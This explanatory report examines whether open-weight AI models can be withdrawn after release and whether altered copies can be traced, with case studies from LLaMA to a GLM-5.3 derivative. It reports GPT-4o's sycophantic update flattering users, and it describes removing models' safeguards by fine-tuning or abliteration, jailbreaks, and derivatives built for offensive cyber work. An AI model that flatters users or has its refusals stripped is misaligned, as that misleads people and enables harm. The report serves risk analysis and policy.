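# Open-weight AI models after publication: whether released weights can be withdrawn and altered copies traced

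## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The weights are numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, determine what the model does. Companies in the United States, Europe and China release open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

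Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has the file can keep using it, whatever the developer later decides. They can also alter the weights and share the new version under another name. It therefore matters whether a developer can withdraw released weights, and whether anyone can recognise and trace altered copies.

### Weights, releases and hosts

Each weight sets how strongly one value inside the network affects another, and training adjusts billions of them until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The model gpt-oss-120b, which the American company OpenAI published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. The file is 60.8 GiB, smaller than some video games. Copying weights therefore costs almost nothing, even though training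 them is very expensive.

A release usually contains more than the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss with its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model processes), example code for running the model, and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify and redistribute the model (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Most developers keep back the training data and training code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint paper by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

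The weights of a hosted model stay on a server. A user types into a website, or a program sends a request through an interface called an API, and only the answer comes back. A model can be both hosted and open. Z.ai runs its own service and also publishes weights, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that its protections cover only the service.

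The hardware needed to run a model at home varies widely. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 GB of memory, which a good laptop can provide. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight H100 processors, which cost upwards of $200,000. Many users of the largest models therefore rent machines or use a commercial host. A host that specialises in serving models knows which ones it is running, and a developer might persuade it to monitor them, but by default the developer sees none of this activity.

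### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights or by training on its outputs. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on selected data, such as text in a language the original handled badly. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training from scratch.

An adapter is a cheaper variant. The original weights stay as they are, and training produces a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them when the model runs. In the popular form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to a matrix of weights *W* is the product of two thin matrices:

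*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns, it holds about 8.3 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter for that matrix holds 46,080 numbers. People can therefore share an adapter as a small file without sharing the model it modifies.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. OpenAI quantized most of gpt-oss-120b's weights to 4.25 bits each before release; at the more usual 16 bits, the file would be about 218 GiB. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each pair or set of corresponding weights, and needs no new data. Since a merged model has several parents, its lineage (the chain of models it derives from) branches.

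Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Anyone who can query a hosted model can attempt to distill it. The new model does not have to share any of the original's weights or its architecture, and deleting every copy of the original would not affect it.

Safeguard removal alters a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Some people do this by fine-tuning the model, and others use abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusal. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident.

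### The controls that end at publication

A company that hosts a model has several ways to deal with misuse or with a fault in the model. All of them depend on every request passing through its servers.

| Control | What a host can do | When others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Check who users are, limit their requests, ban them | Nobody needs an account to run a copy |
| Logs | Record requests and search them for misuse | The developer has no record of private use |
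| Filters | Screen requests and answers with separate programs | The person running the copy can switch them off |
| Updates | Replace the model for all users at once | A new version reaches only those who install it |
| Shutdown | Stop serving the model | Existing copies go on working |

The developer permanently loses these options at release, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The loss applies to every copy outside the developer's own service, though another company that hosts the same weights can keep its own accounts and logs.

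Published weights still carry whatever behavior the developer trained into them, including refusing certain requests, but this protection is weaker than it sounds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them onerous. The difficulty of removing them is called tamper resistance.

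Hosted models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in hosted models from xAI and Google. Those companies can patch these weaknesses. A developer can also patch an open-weight model, but the patch doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can replace a faulty version without users having to do anything, as OpenAI did in 2025. On 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage and user feedback for two days.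 Late on 27 April they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was gone from ChatGPT within a week of the first rollout.

Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one, but copies people had already downloaded would have stayed unchanged. OpenAI knew this beforehand, and wrote in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

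The GPT-4o repair also depended on OpenAI being able to see conversations on its own service, which is how it knew by Sunday that something was wrong. If the model had been running on other people's machines, OpenAI would have had to wait for someone to complain.

### Withdrawal and tracing are separate problems

A developer that publishes a model's weights can neither get them back nor find out where they have gone. These two losses are easy to confuse because a developer that hosts its model keeps both abilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists them as distinct properties of open models. The first is that the developer cannot rescind access, and the second is that it cannot monitor or moderate use.

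If somebody invented a perfect fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that identifies it and all its derivatives, it would solve the problem of tracing altered copies but not of withdrawing them. A model repository could label or delete every altered copy of gpt-oss-120b on its site, and investigators who gained access to a criminal chatbot could tell which model it was built on. But copies on private machines would still run as before.

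Suppose weights worked only on chips that needed a new key from the developer every month. The developer could withdraw the weights by withholding the key, which would disable every copy, even if it didn't know who had copies. But it still wouldn't know which altered versions had existed, or whether one of them had written a particular phishing email. Ordinary published weights have no such lock. For example, gpt-oss runs on widely available software that never contacts OpenAI.

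Partial success at tracing can help with withdrawal, since a repository that recognises a derivative can more easily remove it. Tracing can also mean finding out what produced a suspicious text or image when someone has only that output. One attempt to make this possible is a watermark, a signal deliberately put into a model or its outputs for later detection. A host can add a watermark on its server, but a person running the weights privately can skip that step.

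### Why developers publish anyway

Users want open weights largely because the developer loses this control. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send a patient's notes or a client's accounts to the developer. It also gets a model that the developer cannot change. OpenAI did not announce its April update to GPT-4o or the update's effects in advance, and a company that had built a product on a hosted model would have had to accept the changes. AISI lists having a base to build on that providers cannot change or discontinue as one of the benefits of open weights.

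Researchers need published weights for some work on how models reason internally, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after its owner has retired it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, outside researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone are not enough for every kind of research, a point that advocates of openness tend to leave out. For example, a researcher needs the training data to learn whether a model picked up a bias from it.

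Publishing weights can also help small firms compete, because they can start from an existing model instead of paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Firms and public bodies can also adapt a model to languages or professions that its developer had no commercial reason to serve. The effect on competition is limited, however, because open developers do not usually receive the user feedback that helps companies hosting their own models improve them, and free weights do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

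OpenAI gave a similar mix of reasons for releasing gpt-oss. It said it wanted to reach organisations that could not afford hosted models or needed more flexibility, and that it wanted the open models people around the world build on to be American.

### Marginal risk

Whether these benefits justify a particular release depends on how much harm the release adds. Much of the information a criminal could get from a model is already on the internet, and may also be available from other models. The added harm is usually called marginal risk, a term from Kapoor and colleagues. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search already allow.

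Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then assesses the level of that risk without open models and the defences already in place. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had raised the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

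The marginal risk of publishing weights can differ sharply from one kind of misuse to another. In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. The paper rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run the tools on an ordinary phone or laptop. The rating for software flaws describes the models of early 2024 and needs to be redone as models improve.

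NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, soon used the concept as the basis for its report on open weights. It compared a future release with closed models, other technologies, and the open models already in circulation. It added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

Comparing a new model with existing open models can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, since on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the version that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. The next developer can make the same argument, with gpt-oss-120b now among the existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases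 that look acceptable individually can compound into a substantial total. If ten successive releases each raised a risk by 5 percent, the risk would end up about 63 percent higher than it was before the first release.

Analysts also disagree about where to set the baseline, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The evidence tends to come late because researchers do most of their testing on models that are already out. As NTIA observed, the findings that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

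## Why copies of a published file cannot be called back

On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, of its model Kimi K3. The files take up 1.56 TB on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. The licence requires a separate agreement from hosting businesses whose revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, but it lets people modify the model and pass it on. Moonshot wanted K3 to spread, and had announced on its Kimi website earlier in July that it would release the weights by the 27th and was working with hosting companies on the rollout.

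If Moonshot had wanted K3 back in August, it could have deleted its repository and asked the seven providers to stop. The copies on other people's machines would have been hard to recover for five reasons:

1. Copying is cheap. Over a 1 Gbit/s connection, which many offices and some homes have, 1.56 TB takes about 3.5 hours, and it fits on a single 2 TB drive.
2. Copies are exact. A copy of a copy contains the same numbers as Moonshot's original and works just as well.
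3. Nobody knows who has one. Hugging Face can count downloads, but it can't see a downloader hand a drive to a colleague.
4. The model runs offline, so the developer has no connection through which to disable it.
5. One copy is enough. Whoever keeps it can upload it again, and the public can then download the model as before.

Most of this is true of any digital file. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter says that nobody can feasibly recall weights, like other data, once they are on the internet, and that altered versions are hard to monitor unless their makers upload them publicly. Even if a publisher gets 99 of 100 copies deleted, anyone who finds the last one can still get the model.

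### The chance that every copy disappears

A small calculation shows how demanding complete withdrawal is. Let *n* people hold a copy, and let each of them delete it on request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is:

*P = pⁿ*

If 1,000 people hold copies of a file and each independently has a 99 percent chance of complying with a request to delete it, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten holders would keep their copies. For an even chance of complete deletion, each holder would need a 99.93 percent chance of complying.

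These inputs are invented, and they probably make a recall look easier than it would be. It would be surprising if 99 percent of strangers deleted a useful file because someone asked. A thousand holders is also very few for a popular model. Gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, though many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems.

The formula also assumes that holders act independently. Suppose instead that one compliance rate applies to everyone and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 98 and 100 percent. The average is still 99 percent, but the chance of complete deletion rises to about 5 percent, more than a thousand times higher, because the rate is sometimes very close to 100. This could happen if nearly all the copies were held by a few cloud companies that were subject to the same court.

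Differences between holders make complete deletion less likely. If holders act independently, then for a given average *p*, the chance that they all delete their copies is highest when everyone has the same *p*, and a single holder who will never delete brings it to zero. Popular models are likely to have some holders like that. Pinokio, a site for people who run AI on their own computers, offers an app that copies a Hugging Face repository into the user's own account. One reason it gives for making a copy is that publishers sometimes change their minds and take models down. Another account, AtomicChat, already hosts a full mirror of K3, according to its *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page on Hugging Face.

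### What the lost power to withdraw costs

Suppose people use a model for something dangerous at a constant rate from the day it is released, and the developer finds out on day 30. If the developer hosts the model and shuts it down that day, the misuse ends after 30 days. If the weights are public and the misuse continues for five years, there are 1,826 days of it, about 61 times as much.

Five years of constant misuse may be too pessimistic, since people move on to newer models. If use halves every year instead, with no end date, the ratio is:

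*1 / (1 − 2^(−30/365)) ≈ 18*

Both figures are illustrations, not forecasts for any real model. They depend heavily on how early the developer finds the problem. If that takes a year, the ratio falls to 5 for constant misuse and to 2 for misuse that halves yearly. Being able to withdraw a model therefore helps most when the developer watches it closely in the first weeks. The figures also count only misuse of this one model, and some people who lose access to a hosted model will switch to another.

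The calculation understates the value of takedowns because it assumes that they achieve nothing once weights are public. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. If deleting the official repository and persuading the main hosts to stop cut misuse by 90 percent from day 30, the five-year total would be about 7 times the hosted model's, instead of 61 times. A publisher may therefore still have good reason to remove the copies that are easy to remove, even if others remain.

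### Why fixes do not spread

A corrected version of a model helps only the holders who choose to install it. People exploiting the flaw will not install it, and neither will many careful engineering teams, which keep their software on one version so that the model's behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. Tse and colleagues point out that a large share of applications are built on a small number of base models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

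Altered versions make this worse, because correcting the original does not fix them until their makers rebuild them. Hugging Face user qtum describes making one such version in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. To shrink K3, qtum first ran sample text through the full model for about 11 hours to learn which weights mattered most, then spent 2 hours and 40 minutes quantizing it. If Moonshot corrected K3, qtum would have to repeat both steps, and everyone using qtum's version would have to download more than 500 GB again.

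Releasing even a much newer model does not remove the old one. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

### Distribution without a central host

Deleting a repository works best when everyone downloads from it. Peer-to-peer distribution, which people have long used to share films and software, removes the need for a central repository.

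Peer-to-peer file sharing relies on hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, the publisher cuts a file into pieces and computes a hash for each. A line of text called a magnet link contains one further hash that identifies the whole set. A user's software uses the link to find participants who have the pieces, then downloads from several at once. It checks every piece against its hash, so the user can safely accept data from strangers. A participant with the complete file is called a seeder.

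With this system, no company can delete the file for everybody. A court can order a website to remove its magnet links, but anyone can post the same line of text elsewhere. The risk of tampering would otherwise make unofficial copies less attractive, but if the publisher's original hashes are still known, a user can confirm that a copy from an anonymous source is identical to the official release.

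Engineers also use peer-to-peer tools for ordinary work. CNCF (2026), a foundation that looks after widely used cloud software, described an update that lets its peer-to-peer file-distribution system, Dragonfly, fetch models directly from Hugging Face and ModelScope, two large model repositories.

A site called Pirate Face uses torrents to defeat takedowns. Its page *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises magnet links for open models "that can never be taken down" and counts more than 669,000 models as eligible. But most of the models on the site's trending list had between one and nine seeders, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB model, had one. A file with one seeder is about as fragile as a file on one server. Pirate Face also downloads from Hugging Face while the original is there, so a model depends entirely on seeders only after a takedown.

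Very large files are harder to keep available through peer-to-peer distribution. A volunteer with an upload speed of 50 Mbit/s would need 69 hours to send one copy of K3. A model can remain available this way without a host, but somebody still has to supply the disks and bandwidth.

### Whether size protects the largest models

Being able to keep a copy of a model may not matter much if hardly anyone can run it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors), according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 puts the cost of that hardware at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and its power draw at nearly 45 kW. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but they all have to be in fast memory because the ones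 used change from token to token. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors account for most of the misuse risk from open models of this size.

K3 can run on far fewer than 64 accelerators. On the day of release, AMD (2026) showed it running on one machine with eight of AMD's MI355X processors, each holding about 191 GiB of weights in 288 GiB of memory. The machine completed a full set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, although AMD made no claims about its speed. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 processors as compatible. A user's summary on Hugging Face gives the practical minimum for Nvidia hardware as eight B300s or sixteen of the smaller B200s.

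People can also rent such a machine. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. Eight would cost about $87 an hour, or $2,100 a day, which a small company or a successful criminal group could afford. The rental marketplace Vast.ai advertises this use in its article on *Kimi K3*. Renting does bring back a third party that has the customer's account and payment details and could refuse service.

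Quantization lowers the requirement further but reduces quality. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide offers versions of 861 GB and 594 GB. The larger version's most likely next token matches the original's about 90 percent of the time, and the smaller version's about 79 percent. Qtum also removed 64 of K3's 896 "experts", the blocks of weights the model chooses from for each token, which brought the file down to 503 GiB, just small enough for a machine with 512 GB of memory.

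Qtum found no statistically significant loss from removing the experts, but the earlier quantization had clearly damaged the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 1.35 for the original to 1.96. None of these measurements cover long, difficult tasks, where errors can accumulate. The small versions are also slow. A closely related version generated 6.8 tokens a second on qtum's server, which had eight H100 processors and 2 TB of memory. At that speed, an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 49 minutes.

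People can also get around the size barrier by using smaller models derived from the original. When DeepSeek released R1, most people who said they were running it at home were using one of the distilled versions that DeepSeek published alongside it, according to 爱范儿. These had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full model, and several were small enough to run on a small desktop computer. Moonshot published no distilled versions of K3. Anyone with access to K3 can try to make one, though it will usually be less capable than the original.

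K3's size therefore makes casual private use at full quality difficult and pushes most users towards commercial hosts, which a developer or a government can act against. A takedown in the first months could end much of the model's use. But copies would remain, and someone who can't run K3 today can keep it on a 2 TB drive until the necessary hardware is cheaper.

### Designs that would keep control

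A developer could try to let people run a model on their own machines while keeping the ability to switch it off. Each of the three main ways to do this takes away something that an open-weight release gives users.

The most direct method is hardware locking. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form, and only a protected area inside a particular kind of chip can decrypt them. The chip first sends the developer's server a signed statement identifying the software it is running, a step known as remote attestation. If the server accepts the statement, it returns a temporary key.

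Some of Nvidia's data-centre processors already have protected areas of this kind. Cloud customers use them to keep their data from the company that owns the machine. Locked weights would also have to be protected from the machine's owner, who may be the person the developer wants to stop and may have years to try to extract them. Security researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from several such designs. One success is enough, because the decrypted weights are then an ordinary file that anyone can copy. If 1,000 owners attacked their machines and each machine independently had a 99 percent chance of resisting, the chance that all of them would resist is about 1 in 23,000. Most laptops and older servers also lack the necessary chips.

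Split deployment avoids handing over the complete model. The user downloads most of the layers, the successive stages of computation in the network, and the developer keeps the rest on a server. For every token, the user's machine runs its own layers, sends the intermediate numbers to the server and waits for the result. In a model as wide as K3, that means sending 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each. This is little data, but a 50-millisecond round trip for every token limits the model to 20 tokens a second.

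The developer can still disable the model by refusing requests to the server that runs the missing layers. However, the user sees exactly what goes into those layers and what comes out, and can train replacements on those examples. A small missing part is easier to replace, but a developer that withholds a large part is running something close to a hosted model and paying for much of the computing. The user also loses privacy, since the developer may be able to reconstruct text from the numbers it receives.

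Encrypted inference relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. Usually, the user encrypts a question and the developer's server computes an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The weights stay on the server, so the developer can shut the model down, but the developer can't see what people ask and so can't screen requests for misuse. Alternatively, the developer can encrypt the weights and give them to the user, whose machine produces an encrypted answer that only the developer can decrypt. The developer can then withdraw the model by refusing to decrypt answers.

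Speed is the main obstacle to running a model under homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic arithmetic takes orders of magnitude more work than ordinary arithmetic, and encrypted numbers take up more memory. Some of a language model's operations also have to be replaced with approximations. Researchers have run small networks this way, but a model of K3's size is already difficult to run without encryption.

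Even if engineers overcame these limits, the result would not be an open-weight model. Hospitals and researchers would lose the independence that draws them to open weights. That independence comes from holding the weights in usable form, and anyone who does so can also save a copy.

Locks may be more useful before an open release than as a substitute for one. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can always open a closed model later. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer first gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its safeguards or release plans.

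## Cases in which a released model was withdrawn

Developers and platforms have tried several times since 2023 to withdraw a released model. In the best-known cases at least one copy stayed available, as would be expected of files that are easy to copy. The attempts varied more in how much harder they made the model to find and use, and there is less evidence on that.

### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights.

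Meta had never meant to give the model to the public, and it then tried to limit its spread by sending takedown notices to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It sent them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright holders ask online services to take down infringing material. One notice targeted llama-dl, a short script on GitHub that contained no weights but downloaded them from elsewhere.

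The notices could work on companies with a legal department. They did nothing to the torrent, and people kept building on the leaked files. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran quantized LLaMA models on ordinary laptops. Soon afterwards a group of university researchers released a chatbot called Vicuna, which they had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the difference between the two sets of weights:

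*D = W(Vicuna) − W(LLaMA)*

A user had to add *D* to a copy of LLaMA to get a working model. Anyone with the leaked files could do this as easily as an approved researcher.

The leak shows how little a restricted release protects weights once many people hold the files. If Meta had approved 1,000 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak would have been 63 percent. The case is a poor test of whether takedown notices reduce use, because few people had any reason to look for the leaked model after July 2023. That month Meta released Llama 2, a better model, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

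### Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft team called WizardLM announced three language models on Hugging Face. It published the weights of the largest and smallest models and promised those of the middle one, which had 70 billion parameters, within days. Microsoft deleted the published weights a few hours later. The team had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that the company requires before a release, according to *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, an article by the technology news outlet 404 Media. Toxicity testing checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

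Users commenting under the announcement did not know at first why the weights had been removed. One noticed that they had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier, and another accused Hugging Face of censorship. Someone then suggested that the cause was probably an internal Microsoft policy.

Several people who had already downloaded the models uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits redistribution, so Microsoft lacked the copyright claim that Meta had used a year earlier.

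Microsoft reacted about as fast as a developer can, but it was still too late to withdraw the weights it had already posted. It had not yet posted the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model, so it could still hold those back.

404 Media concluded about a week later that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. That is probably right, but the case is weaker evidence than it appears. Microsoft is known only to have deleted its own copy, which is little evidence of how a determined recall would have gone. The model might also have passed the test it missed. If it had turned out to be dangerous, some of the people hosting copies might have agreed to take them down.

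### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Runway, an American company that makes image and video software, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. The model turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing behind the Stable Diffusion models, promptly asked Hugging Face to take it down, claiming the release was a leak of Stability's intellectual property, but then dropped the request.

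In late August 2024, Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository from Hugging Face, along with its other repositories there, without giving a public reason. Some users connected the decision to the model's training data, which was drawn from LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images. Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse material through those links in December 2023. Runway did not confirm the connection, and the eight-month gap makes the timing only weak support for it.

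By then the model had been public for about 22 months. Many programs fetched it automatically from Runway's repository by name, and these stopped working until somebody changed the name in the code. Users soon put the same files on Hugging Face under another account, and a programmer who knew the new address could fix a broken program in a minute.

Derivatives of the model also remained available. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai, the largest site for sharing altered image models, using data collected up to January 2025. Most of the ten were derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a later version, SDXL. Runway's deletion did not affect any of them because each is a complete model with its own file.

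Deleting a popular repository can also create a security problem. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an attacker can sometimes register an abandoned account name, recreate the old path and put a malicious model there. Software that looks up models by name alone may then download it. A publisher withdrawing a model may therefore do better to remove the files and leave a notice in the repository than to delete the account.

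### Civitai's ban on models of real people, 2025

Civitai tried to remove tens of thousands of models, while the other withdrawals concerned only one or a few. People there mostly share LoRA adapters for image models, each of which adds a style, a character or a face. About 15 percent of the adapters that Wagner and Cetinic recorded imitated a particular person.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, many of which were used to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site had come under pressure from payment processors and also attributed the decision partly to new AI laws in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic's records of the site begin in November 2022, so the oldest models could have been public for about two and a half years by then.

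Earlier in May, Civitai had indicated that the payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, and some users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord. When the company announced the ban, it promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before the deletions, and the archivists sped up. One of them shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

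Adapters are small, which made this easy. If they averaged 100 MB, 50,000 of them would take up 5 TB, which fits on a single hard drive.

Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models. About two months after the ban, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. The archivists had uploaded them under names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. They had also built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, Civitai address or SHA-256 hash and get a page with sample images and links to the copies.

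The journalist found the copies through the same index. Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, addresses and hashes, which the journalist looked up on the archivists' site.

The two totals suggest that about 10 percent of the deleted models were back within two months. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out models that people kept on their own drives, shared privately or uploaded to other sites, as well as any that the archivists had not yet listed. The archivists were still finding and uploading more when the article appeared. The number of deleted models is also uncertain. Wagner and Cetinic's January data imply about 33,000 adapters of real people, so either the number grew quickly before the ban or Civitai deleted models outside the category Wagner and Cetinic used.

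Hugging Face could have found many of the copies itself. It computes SHA-256 hashes for the large files it stores, and renaming a file does not change its hash. With the researchers' spreadsheet, it could have searched for all the deleted models automatically. Such a search would have found only unaltered files, but the archivists had a reason not to alter them, because they wanted people to be able to look up the originals by hash.

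More than a week after the 404 Media report, the models were still on Hugging Face, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer then sent the company links to every model it had looked at. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not banned the people who had uploaded the most. Another brief search found many more models from the same accounts. Asked for comment, the company said it was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they found.

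It is unclear how many of the 5,000 remain. A report by a European watchdog a year later suggests that Hugging Face had not become much stricter about such tools in general. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine leading image tools the watchdog tested on the site would undress a woman on a plain request, and that only 3 percent of tools had any moderation. These figures are not specific to the Civitai copies.

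Civitai's ban shows that a withdrawal can fail even when the platform controls the main source of supply and intends to enforce its decision. Its advance notice gave the archivists weeks to copy models. Deleting the models before announcing the ban would probably have let them save fewer, but it would also have treated honest uploaders worse, since some may have had no other copy of their work. The second platform contributed at least as much to the failure. Its rules banned sexual content made without consent, but none explicitly covered a model that merely reproduces someone's likeness, and some of the re-uploaded models, including two of Vladimir Putin, could plausibly be used for satire.

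None of this shows whether fewer people made such images after May. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Civitai kept download counts for its models and Hugging Face publishes them for many repositories, so a researcher could compare downloads of the same models before and after the move. This comparison would not count private copies.

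### A derivative of GLM-5.3, 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a language model from Z.ai. A user called Audnai had removed the model's safeguards and put the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in the altered version's name. Stokel-Walker reported the removal in Transformer on 11 November (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to write malicious code, but the company did not answer questions about why it had removed this one and left others up.

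The derivative cannot have been public for more than about five weeks, because the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face only on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Those two weeks were Z.ai's last chance to decide who could use the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete cyber exploits without human help.

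It is not known whether copies of Audnai's version survive, but close substitutes were available. In November Audnai still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Audnai reported that this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in its own tests. Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Another account, dealignai, offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing).

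The WizardLM-2 re-uploads were copies of the same files, but the substitutes for Audnai's model were different files that did much the same job, so deleting every copy of that model would not have removed them. Anyone with the original GLM-5.3 and a safeguard-removal tool could also make a new one. A platform that wants to keep such models off its site therefore has to apply a rule to all of them, but Hugging Face seems to have acted on a single model with an unusually blunt name. Its rule is hard to apply consistently, because the maker of a model without safeguards did not necessarily design it for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine".

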